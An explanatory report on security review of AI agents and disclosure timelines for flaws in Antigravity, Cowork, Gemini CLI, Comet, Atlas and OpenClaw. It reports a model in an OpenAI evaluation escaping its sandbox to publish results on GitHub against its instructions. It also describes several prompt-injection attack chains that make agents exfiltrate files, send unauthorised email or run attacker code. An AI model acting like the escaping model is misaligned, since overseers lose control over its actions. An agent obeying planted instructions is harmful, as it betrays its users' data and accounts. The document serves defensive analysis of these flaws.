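# Security review before the launch of AI agents, and how soon flaws surface afterwards

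## Agents, launches and security reviews

An AI agent is a product in which a language model takes actions through tools such as a web browser, a terminal, files or an email account. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). An agent's software turns that text into clicks, commands and messages, while an ordinary chatbot only shows it to a person.

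Outside researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in agents within hours or days of launch. A serious flaw is either a weakness that lets an outsider steal data, run code or act as the user, or a tendency of the agent to take harmful actions that nobody authorised. A pre-launch security review is the work a company does to find and fix such flaws before launch. How much an early discovery reveals about that review depends on the type of flaw, whether any of the company's tests could have caught it, and which day counts as the launch.

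### What an agent has that a chatbot lacks

NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. The notice excludes chatbots and systems that only look up documents before answering, unless someone has set them up to act on their own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is more concrete, requiring that an agent be able to make at least three tool calls without help and change things on a computer.

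An agent's security depends on which capabilities it has at the same time. *The Framing Gap* (2026) lists three: access to secrets (such as passwords or private conversations), the ability to read content from strangers, and the ability to act on the outside world. An agent inside a browser tends to have all three from the start, because the user has already signed in to email and the bank, the agent reads whatever page it lands on, and it can click and type.

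Withholding the user's credentials from an agent considerably reduces the risk from prompt injection. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT Atlas browser a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without them. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) reports that the company's security chief recommended this mode for any task that does not need the user's accounts.

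### From hidden text to an unwanted letter

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent acts for an attacker instead of its user. NIST calls the version aimed at agents "agent hijacking". *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) demonstrates an attack whose result is more embarrassing than dangerous.

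An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on that, the agent comes across the email, and the model treats the planted text as an authoritative instruction. The agent sends the resignation letter and never writes the out-of-office reply. The attacker needs no password or browser bug, because the agent is designed to read and send mail.

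A model can follow instructions planted in a web page or email because the agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every opened page or email into one sequence of tokens. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process all of this text, and that the architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data. Developers do label text as coming from the user or from a tool, and they train models to give tool text less authority.

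Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well those labels work. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different labels, so that the probes would learn only the effect of the label. They then ran them on a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. The role the model assigned to its own reasoning depended on the wording and hardly at all on the label. Passages of that reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with the labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words.

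The same measurement correlates with the success of real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated test conditions, rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion to 70% where they showed the most. Their experiment also suggests a cause. When they reworded one family of injected texts to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

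Security engineers have seen data confused with instructions before, in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the commands separate from the form's contents, so the database cannot execute the contents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because a language model only predicts the next token and has no equivalent place to put the separation. Filters for known attack phrases do not help much either, because an attacker can reword endlessly.

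He advises treating the model as "inherently confusable" and relying on ordinary code to limit what the agent can do, whatever the model outputs. He particularly likes the rule that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. This rule would have stopped the resignation letter, but it would also prevent much of what makes an inbox agent useful.

Others are slightly more open to the possibility of a solution. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls separating instructions from data an open research problem, adding "if attainable", and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" but expects to keep making attacks harder and more expensive. Willison, a programmer who has written about the problem for years, doubts that this is enough, because a motivated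 attacker needs only one way past the guardrails. These sources disagree mostly about how much remaining risk is acceptable when an agent has someone's logins.

### Bugs, model weaknesses and harm without an attacker

Prompt injection is a weakness of the model. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* distinguishes two other ways that agents fail.

Some flaws are ordinary software bugs in the code around the model, such as a faulty login check or a memory management error. Others are weaknesses of the model itself, including indirect prompt injection and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the model's training data. A model can also do harm without being attacked, for instance by meeting a goal as literally stated but in a way its user never wanted.

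OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of harm without an attacker. During an internal evaluation, a model told to post its results only to Slack got out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and published them on GitHub. The benchmark's own instructions asked for GitHub, so the model had two conflicting orders. Earlier models were less persistent and had given up. The case also shows that the categories can overlap, because the model chose the forbidden action but could carry it out only through an ordinary vulnerability in the sandbox.

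The distinction matters most when a company announces a fix, because "fixed within a day" is a much stronger claim about a bug than about a prompt injection. A patch to a faulty login check can close that hole completely. Retraining a model against a newly found injection makes similar attacks less likely to work, but doesn't guarantee that a reworded one will fail. When an agent acts harmfully without an attacker, the company needs to change the training and have monitoring that can stop the agent partway through a task.

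### Four kinds of work before launch

"Safety testing" can refer to any of four activities, and a company may do one thoroughly and another barely at all.

In a code and architecture review, engineers examine how the product is built, including which credentials the agent holds, what it can reach, and which actions the surrounding software will block regardless of the model's output. Much of this is standard practice. NIST mentions least privilege, the principle that each component gets only the access it needs. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that those who responded to NIST widely agreed that such principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

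In red teaming of the finished product, people or programs deliberately try to make it fail with its tools, logins and filters in place. For Atlas, OpenAI used human testers and also trained a language model to attack the agent. The automated attacker drafts an injection, tries it on a simulation of the agent, gets a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and uses it to revise the draft, repeating the process several times. It found attacks that steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, including strategies that neither the human testers nor outside reports had found.

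A good red-teaming score also needs careful reading, because even an attack success rate of zero shows only that the attacks tested failed. In the tests behind *The Framing Gap*, ten classes of injection succeeded 19.5% of the time against a small open model, 10% against GPT-4o mini and never against GPT-4o. The paper cautions that pooled rates like these depend on the wordings chosen for the attacks.

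Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do in the hands of someone who wants to cause great harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control. Testers try to bring out everything the model can do so that they don't underestimate it, a practice that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as common to developers' policies. The results can decide whether a model is released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many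 well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to cause harm, such as whether it follows its instructions and respects limits on a long task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places these tests at the internal deployment stage, alongside close monitoring. The GitHub incident shows why testing and monitoring belong together. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed that behaviour, and the company paused access and built new tests based on what had gone wrong.

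A browser agent could quite possibly have sent the resignation letter even if its model had passed both the capability tests and the alignment tests. Sending an email is nowhere near a dangerous capability, so no threshold applies. The model doesn't need any bad tendency either, because it is trying to follow instructions and has mistaken whose instructions they are. *The Framing Gap* calls this "instruction/data confusion, not defeated alignment". A bug in the browser extension would be even further from what those tests examine. Staufer and colleagues make the general point that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model.

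Only reviewing the design of the assembled product and red teaming it as a whole directly address whether an agent built on Astra would obey instructions in a stranger's email. Astra's rating for hacking ability does not show whether the agent would do so.

### From internal use to general availability

Companies usually release a product in stages, first to employees, then to invited testers, and then to a wider group in a research preview or beta, when they still describe it as unfinished. General availability comes last. Google's *What are software testing phases and GA?* defines the later labels fairly strictly for its Workspace products. A beta is ready for broader customer testing, usually carries no service guarantee and lasts about six months on average. A generally available product is open to all customers and ready for production use.

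Release labels are looser for agents, and the "launch" date can vary by weeks depending on which stage counts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a browser extension now called Claude in Chrome. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes* date the launch to 26 August 2025, but this was a pilot for 1,000 Max plan subscribers, with a waiting list for others. Anthropic expanded the pilot to 10,000 on 16 September. It later moved the extension from research preview to beta and opened it to every Max subscriber. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* now lists the extension as available on all paid plans.

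Strictly, a launch is the first day that people outside the company and its invited testers can use the product. By that standard, the August pilot was a limited preview, and the launch came with the beta. The choice of launch date affects time to discovery, which is the number of days from launch to the first known finding of a given flaw. If someone found a flaw on the second day of the beta, its time to discovery would be two days counted from the beta, but more than three weeks counted from the start of the pilot.

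### How a finding becomes public

A flaw may be discovered well before it becomes public. Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes a typical process, though it covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. For reports made from 1 January 2027, the company aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. Earlier reports have a 90-day deadline.

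A vendor that is making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to seven days. When a vendor does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, the company generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it.

For flaws in its own products, Anthropic asks outside researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation.

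Publication can trail discovery by months. A researcher who finds a flaw on launch day and waits out a 90-day deadline will publish three months later, and a reader who sees only the publication date will think the flaw took that long to find. If the researcher doesn't say when they found the flaw, the publication date gives only an upper limit on how long it took to find. Reports held back until a fix is ready are not yet public, so a count of known flaws in the first weeks after a launch is likely to be too low.

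## When a flaw counts as new, inherited or accepted

Six dates in a flaw's history matter for judging a launch. Introduction is the day the vulnerable code or behaviour enters the product, and launch is the day outsiders can first use the product. Discovery is when somebody first notices the flaw, report is when they tell the vendor, and publication is when everyone else can read about it. The fix is the day the vendor ships a change that removes the flaw. These dates can come in almost any order. For example, researchers sometimes report a flaw before the product that will contain it exists.

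Most of the six dates are public for one flaw in Antigravity, a coding agent that Google launched on 18 November 2025. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a file-search tool that passed its input to another program without checking it. Text planted in a source file could make the agent run an attacker's code, even in Secure Mode, the product's strictest setting. Lisichkin's firm, Pillar Security, reported the flaw to Google on 7 January 2026. Google accepted the report on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March. Pillar published its findings on 20 April.

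The flaw was reported 50 days after launch, fixed after 102 days and made public after 153. (CyberScoop, citing Pillar's timeline, dates the report to 6 January, which would be 49 days after launch.) Counting to the publication date would make the flaw seem to have taken three times as long to surface. Secondhand accounts can also obscure what happened. OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, calls the flaw a realised incident, although Lisichkin describes only a test.

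Pillar does not say when the weakness was discovered, so 50 days is only an upper limit on the time to discovery. The date the weakness was introduced is also not given. If a December update introduced it, it was open for a few weeks at most before Pillar reported it, and no review before the November launch could have caught it.

"Found within a day" usually means that someone discovered the flaw within a day of launch. But if the flaw had been in the code for half a year and somebody had already written about it, the day is how long someone took to check whether it had been fixed. If the day is counted from launch to publication, the finder also published without waiting for a fix.

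### Antigravity's first week

Antigravity is a code editor, built on Microsoft's VS Code, whose agent can work in the editor, the terminal and a browser. The security firm Mindgard says in *Forced Descent* (2025) that it found a flaw on 19 November, the day after launch, and reported it the same day. A project folder prepared by an attacker could plant code that ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user uninstalled and reinstalled the program.

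The user first had to mark the folder as trusted. In ordinary VS Code, people can decline and still do most of their work, but in Antigravity the agent didn't load unless they agreed. The attack also worked with every relevant safety setting at its strictest.

Google changed its position several times within the week. On 21 November it closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying it already knew about the issue, but reopened it the same day after Mindgard objected. On 25 November Google widened the wording of its public list of known issues without telling Mindgard, and Mindgard published its findings. Late that day Google wrote that it had passed the report to the product team, which would decide whether the flaw needed a fix. Google's first impression was that the issue was not severe enough for a reward. Mindgard's page, last updated on 8 December, records no fix.

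Whether Google knew about this flaw depends on how broadly one reads the two entries on its list. One covered hidden instructions that make the agent leak data, and the other hidden instructions that make it run commands when the user has allowed automatic execution. Mindgard argues that its finding fits neither, partly because the agent was obeying the project's rules file as designed, so nobody had injected anything. That part of the argument is weak, because a rules file written by a stranger is untrusted content and the agent still acts for an attacker.

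The rest of the argument is stronger. In its list, Google asked people to report command execution that happened with automatic execution switched off, and Mindgard's attack worked with it off. Neither entry mentioned a backdoor that outlasts the project it came from.

In May 2025, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported several vulnerabilities to Windsurf, the maker of an AI code editor. Google later paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's code and based its own editor, Antigravity, on it, so Rehberger already had a list of things to check in Antigravity. His post *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* says that Google had not dealt with his earlier reports.

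The post, published a week after launch, describes five weaknesses. Rehberger traces two of them directly to Windsurf. Both let hidden instructions send a developer's secrets to an attacker. A third comes from Gemini, which follows instructions written in characters that people cannot see. He first reported this behaviour when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and products built on Gemini inherit it. The other two were that the model itself determined which terminal commands were safe to run, and that the agent could use connected outside tools without human approval.

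Google gave other researchers similar answers. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, notes that a pseudonymous researcher, p1njc70r, had reported one of the same data leaks during launch week and that Google had called it intended behaviour. Yet Google also said in its list of known issues that it was working to fix them, which is hard to reconcile with that answer. "Intended behaviour" looks more like a status used to close tickets than a considered view of how the product should work. The status still matters to researchers, because known issues earn no bounty.

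Rehberger guesses that Antigravity's release caught Google's security team a bit off guard, since the company began documenting the problems publicly only after researchers had started to report them. But Google did know about the general danger. Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025), published two days after launch, quotes terms of use that describe the product as "known to have certain security limitations", including data theft and unauthorised code execution. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, which shows how a poisoned web page can be used to steal credentials, also describes Google's approach as a disclaimer about existing risks.

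*The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) reports that on Macs, Antigravity exposed a page containing the user's login token to the local network. Google paid a bounty and fixed this in January 2026, but assigned no CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). It dismissed Magid and Kupchik's report that a program already running on the machine could take such a token, because its policy excludes purely local attacks. The two flaws that Google is known to have fixed, the exposed page and Pillar's, each involved a specific piece of faulty code, although Pillar's attack began with a prompt injection.

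### Cowork and the report from October

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work, which reads and edits files in folders the user picks. Anthropic launched it on 12 January 2026 as a "research preview". At first, only subscribers to the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, could use it (Willison, 2026). Anyone willing to pay could join, so this was a launch in the strict sense despite the label.

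Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's confidential files to an attacker without prompting the user for approval. The main demonstration used Haiku, a small Claude model, but the larger and more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test.

Cowork ran its code inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, which blocked most internet traffic. It let through traffic to Anthropic's own servers, however, without checking whose account was receiving the files. Rehberger had already described this opening in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, which concerns the code-running feature of Claude's chat product. (Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) places the original flaw in Claude Code, the company's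 coding agent, but Rehberger's own write-up does not.)

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling the flaw a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that the default network settings were an ordinary security vulnerability. By 30 October Anthropic had confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope and that a process "hiccup" had led to the closure.

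That first report came 79 days before Cowork's launch. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* adds that Anthropic had talked of building the product in a week and a half. If that is right, the report is probably older than any of Cowork's own code. The two days between launch and demonstration would then be very weak evidence of how hard the flaw was to find, because PromptArmor needed only to try a published attack on a new product and write up the result.

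Anthropic had in a sense disclosed the risk even earlier. In September, it warned in its documentation for a new file feature that outsiders could trick Claude into "reading and/or leaking sensitive data" (quoted in Underhill, 2025, *Claude's File Feature Poses Security Risks*). When it launched Cowork, Anthropic advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection.

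Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. PromptArmor agreed, and pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops. PromptArmor said it published immediately because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and left it to users, who therefore ought to know what an attack looked like.

Apostol reported on 16 January 2026, in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, that Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) lists the file theft among the risks the company missed and says that it has fixed the flaw, without giving a date. "Missed" is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless Cowork's designers never connected that report to their product.

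Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* still tells users to watch for signs of prompt injection and strongly advises against using Cowork's browser features for anything involving sensitive information.

### Telling the three apart

A flaw is new if nobody had reported it in an earlier product or component before the launch. It is inherited if somebody had and the product still shipped with it. It is an accepted risk if the vendor knew about it and chose to ship, usually with a warning. A flaw can be both inherited and accepted, but an inherited flaw is not an accepted risk if the vendor didn't know about it.

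| Flaw | Earliest known report | Shown in this product | Fix | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity: persistent backdoor (Mindgard) | 19 November 2025 | Day 1 | None recorded by 8 December 2025 | New, though Google first called it known |
| Antigravity: data leaks from Windsurf's code (Embrace The Red) | May 2025 | By day 7 | No date published | Inherited, and accepted as a known issue |
| Antigravity: file-search tool (Lisichkin) | 7 January 2026 | Day 50 | 28 February 2026 | New |
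| Cowork: file theft (PromptArmor) | 25 October 2025, in Claude's chat product | Day 2 | Between mid-January and May 2026 | Inherited, and accepted in general terms |

Calling a flaw new is always provisional, because old code can contain flaws that nobody has reported. Magid and Kupchik found names from Windsurf's agent still in Antigravity's internals, so the flaw Pillar reported might be older than Antigravity. It counts as new only because no earlier report of it has been found. The type of mistake was already familiar, since Lisichkin sees the same pattern of tools not checking their inputs in Pillar's earlier research on Cursor, another AI code editor.

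Testing time hardly matters for inherited flaws. Google could have learned of the Windsurf leaks by reading Windsurf's old vulnerability reports, and Anthropic had Rehberger's report in its own system. Reviewers have to search for new flaws, so more time gives them a better chance of finding one.

Accepted risk is the hardest of the three categories to define, because a single warning can cover both flaws the vendor cannot fix and flaws it could fix but hasn't. Any company that ships an agent able to read strangers' documents accepts some risk of prompt injection, but that doesn't mean it must accept everything an injection could do.

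In October, Embrace The Red had suggested that Anthropic's sandbox should communicate only with the logged-in user's account. That would have closed this route for stealing files, even if the model was fooled. Rehberger also considered the Antigravity problems "relatively simple bug fixes", at least when it came to making the default settings safe.

A vendor's claim to have accepted a risk is most convincing when the vendor described that risk and its actual effects before anyone reported it. A line in the terms of use about "certain security limitations" is too vague to meet that standard for a backdoor that survives reinstallation. Google's edits to its list of known issues make the standard harder to apply, because anyone who first read the list after 25 November would see a broader set of issues than it contained when Mindgard reported its flaw. Mindgard asked Google to be open about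 such changes, which seems a modest request.

### What vendors leave out of their bug bounties

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its rules show which flaws a vendor will treat as its own problem. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied these rules at 264 AI vendors. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, and looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches.

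Piao and colleagues found policies for reporting flaws at 168 of 264 vendors. The other 96 (36%) had no public reporting channel, not even an email address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The team split what those vendors wrote into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers independently coded 100 passages and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to the policies from 2018 to 2025.

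Whether a flaw is in scope depends heavily on how the policy describes it. Where vendors defined flaws by the security rule they break, such as one customer reading another's data, 91% of mentions put them in scope. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions (71%), jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) in 3 of 11, and false statements by the model, usually called hallucinations, in 1 of 7. These numbers are small and count what policies mention, so they are a rough guide to what a typical vendor would accept.

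Vendors gave several reasons for exclusions. Eight wanted a demonstrable security impact, and seven considered the behaviour expected of a model. Five objected that the results were not reproducible. Four considered the risk low, and two, including OpenAI, argued that they could not patch the problem directly. Google argued against paying for jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That reasoning does not apply to indirect prompt injection, where the victim is a user who has done nothing wrong.

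How a flaw is described can affect whether it is in scope. Rehberger's October report described a network setting that let data out, while Anthropic's reviewer saw a model misbehaving. Both descriptions fit the facts, but only the first was in scope.

A good policy also doesn't ensure good handling. Piao and colleagues put Google and Anthropic among just nine "active supporters", the vendors with the clearest and most welcoming rules for AI reports, but each company first closed a report that it later reopened or conceded was in scope. Conversely, Cursor had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy did not mention AI flaws. Piao and colleagues assessed written rules and could not see private bounty programmes or what happened to individual reports.

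### How the dates mislead

A popular product attracts more people looking for flaws. At least five separate finders published or reported weaknesses in Antigravity within about a week of its launch. The same flaws in an obscure editor might have gone unnoticed for months, so a short time to discovery partly reflects a product's popularity. Piao and colleagues warn of a related bias in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that relies heavily on media reports and therefore favours newsworthy cases.

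Finders also reuse attacks that have worked before. Magid and Kupchik had already taken login tokens from the desktop apps of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and they were waiting for Google to release one so they could "complete the set". Each new agent faces more ready-made attacks than the last, so flaws could surface sooner after launch even if companies' reviews were not getting worse.

No count includes unpublished flaws. When Embrace The Red published its five weaknesses in Antigravity, it was withholding others until Google fixed them, declined to fix them or ran out of time. Criminals also have good reason to keep the flaws they find secret.

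Flaws that companies find themselves are even harder to see. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* describes a flaw that Anthropic said it had found and fixed before outside researchers reported it. The fix appeared in a public code repository on 27 March 2026 and reached users on 31 March, but Anthropic reportedly gave the flaw no CVE number and left it out of the release notes. If the researchers had not found the same flaw, hardly anyone would know it had existed. Flaws that a company removes before launch normally leave no public trace, so the public record consists mostly of flaws that reviews missed.

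Many of the finders have something to sell. Mindgard offers AI security testing, PromptArmor and Pillar are also AI security firms, and Magid and Kupchik end their article by recommending their employer's monitoring product. Such firms get good publicity from finding a flaw the day after a famous launch, and Mindgard's list of key points begins "Within 24 hours of launch". A competitor of the vendor would have a more obvious motive, but these four firms sell protection for agents and are not known for selling rival agents.

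Google fixed the flaw Pillar reported and paid a bounty for it, and Anthropic fixed the one in Cowork, so the security firms' commercial interest does not make their findings false. It is a better reason for caution about severity, where vendors have an interest too, because Google avoids a bounty and some embarrassment whenever it classes a report as a known issue. Commercial interest also affects which results are published. A firm that breaks a new agent in a day will publish, but one that spends three weeks on another agent and finds nothing probably won't, which skews the published discovery times toward shorter ones.

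## How soon serious flaws surfaced, product by product

Google released Gemini CLI, an agent that helps developers explore and write code from the command line, on 25 June 2025. On 27 June the security firm Tracebit reported to Google that the program could silently run an attacker's commands on a developer's computer. Google shipped a fix on 25 July, and Tracebit published its findings on 28 July, the date the two had agreed. ITPro's *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool* also dates the discovery to two days after launch.

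The victim only had to download an unfamiliar project and ask the agent about it. The attack combined three weaknesses. The model followed instructions hidden in one of the project's text files. Gemini CLI asked permission before running a command, but users could approve a command for the rest of the session, and the program checked later commands against the approved one too crudely to detect a malicious command. The display could also omit the harmful part of a command.

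Only the first of these is a weakness of the model, and the other two are ordinary bugs that Google's rivals had avoided. Tracebit looked for the same problem in OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents and did not find it, which it attributes to stricter command checks and models that seemed harder to fool. The discovery within two days is more embarrassing for Google than a pure prompt injection would have been, because competitors already had a working defence.

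Slow triage took up most of the month before the fix. Google first gave the report a low priority and raised it to the highest only on 23 July, 26 days later. The fix followed within two days. Meanwhile, several other people had independently found at least the faulty command check, so an attacker could quite possibly have found it too.

Google replied that the tool's security centred on sandboxing, and that users who chose to run it without a sandbox saw a permanent red warning. But the tool ran without a sandbox by default, so many users had probably not made that choice.

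### Comet and the fixes that did not hold

Perplexity, an AI search company, opened its Comet browser to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 9 July 2025. Sixteen days later, engineers at the browser company Brave found a serious flaw and reported it the same day. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes how a comment on a public web page could let a stranger take over a user's Perplexity account. The user only had to ask Comet to summarise the page.

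Brave competes with Perplexity and was building an agent for its own browser at the time, so it had an interest in making Comet look unsafe. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days.

Fixing the flaw took longer. Perplexity made a first change on 27 July, and Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. Brave tested again on 13 August and thought the flaw was gone. It published its findings on 20 August, then added a note saying that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack. The fix took two days if measured to Perplexity's first change and 19 days if measured to Brave's 13 August test, but Brave's later note means the time to a full fix is unknown.

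A second serious report came on 22 October 2025. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent also searched the user's computer for sensitive files and sent their contents to the attacker. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* reports that a related attack could take over the user's password manager if they were already signed in.

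Perplexity acknowledged this flaw on 4 December and delivered a fix on 23 January 2026. Zenity found a way round it within four days, and Perplexity issued another patch on 11 February. On 13 February, 114 days after the original report, Zenity confirmed that the second patch worked. The findings became public in March, more than four months after Perplexity first heard of them.

Unlike most prompt injection defences, Perplexity's final fix holds whatever the model outputs, because the browser's own code blocks the agent from opening local files. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this sort of limit. The fix closes only one route, and the agent can still misread an invitation and cause other harm with its remaining access.

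One reported flaw in Comet is disputed. The security firm SquareX reported that a hidden interface in the browser could run commands on the user's computer. Perplexity called the research false and said SquareX had sent only a link to a document it could not open. SquareX replied that three outside researchers had reproduced the attack and that Perplexity had quietly switched the interface off. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* reports both positions. The MIT AI Agent Index lists the interface among Comet's reported problems, alongside Brave's finding. If SquareX is right about the update, Perplexity disabled the interface while denying that it was dangerous, though it might have done so just to end the argument.

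### Atlas in its first nine days

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas on Tuesday 21 October 2025. By early Thursday, several people had posted successful prompt injections against it on social media, according to *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025). One attack showed that a web page could make the agent replace whatever the user had copied with a malicious link. A user who later pasted the link could end up on a fake login page and give away a password.

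These demonstrations came within two days of Atlas's launch, and some may have come within hours. A post Brave published hours after the launch showed that AI browsers as a category were vulnerable, but its examples came from Comet and from Fellou, a smaller AI browser, not from Atlas.

OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied publicly on 22 October. He said the company had done extensive red teaming, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, and added overlapping guardrails and systems to detect attacks. He also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to spend serious time on it. OpenAI had set up rapid response systems to block new attack campaigns as it learned of them.

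Willison liked the rapid response because OpenAI can watch for new attack patterns across all its users. He was less impressed by Watch Mode, which is supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away. He tried it on GitHub and a bank's website, and Atlas kept working after he switched to another application. This was one person's quick test, but it tested a protection that Stuckey had just described.

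More findings followed when the browser was just over a week old. ITPro's *Cyber researchers have already identified several big security vulnerabilities* describes two. The security firm LayerX found that a malicious site could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts between conversations, and that these instructions could later cause an attacker's code to run. NeuralTrust, another security firm, found that Atlas could mistake a malformed web address for a request typed by the user, and so trust it more than ordinary page text.

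The memory flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser, so it was not strictly a flaw in Atlas. LayerX argued that Atlas made it worse because users are signed in to ChatGPT by default and the browser blocked few phishing pages. NeuralTrust's finding is more clearly a flaw in Atlas, because it depends on how the browser's address bar handles text.

The clipboard attack is a weaker example of a serious flaw than either of these, because the victim still has to paste the link and then fall for the page. Measuring to the LayerX report instead would increase Atlas's time to discovery from two days to a little over a week.

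### OpenClaw, ignored for two months and broken in two hours

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. Its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, first published it as Warelay on 24 November 2025. It became Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and then OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

The first serious flaw with a precise date came to light on 26 January, 63 days after the original release. Branquinho (2026), in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, describes how the security firm Ethiack ran its automated testing agent against a live copy of OpenClaw. The test began at 13:21 and confirmed a flaw at 15:05. If a victim visited one malicious web page, an attacker could take control of the assistant and run commands on the victim's machine. Ethiack reported the flaw that evening, and the maintainers fixed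 it in the source code on 28 January.

Another firm, depthfirst, found the same flaw independently. Its *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), published on 1 February, attributes the first part of the discovery to an automated scan of the source code. Secondary accounts have confused the order of events. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* names only depthfirst as the discoverer and dates the first public disclosure to 3 February, five days after Ethiack's post.

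The flaw in OpenClaw took 63 days to surface mostly because the product was not yet well known and hardly anyone had been looking. Finding it took under two hours. CyberInsider reports that the number of running copies rose from 1,000 to more than 21,000 in the last week of January. The code was also changing quickly, so the vulnerable part may not have existed in November.

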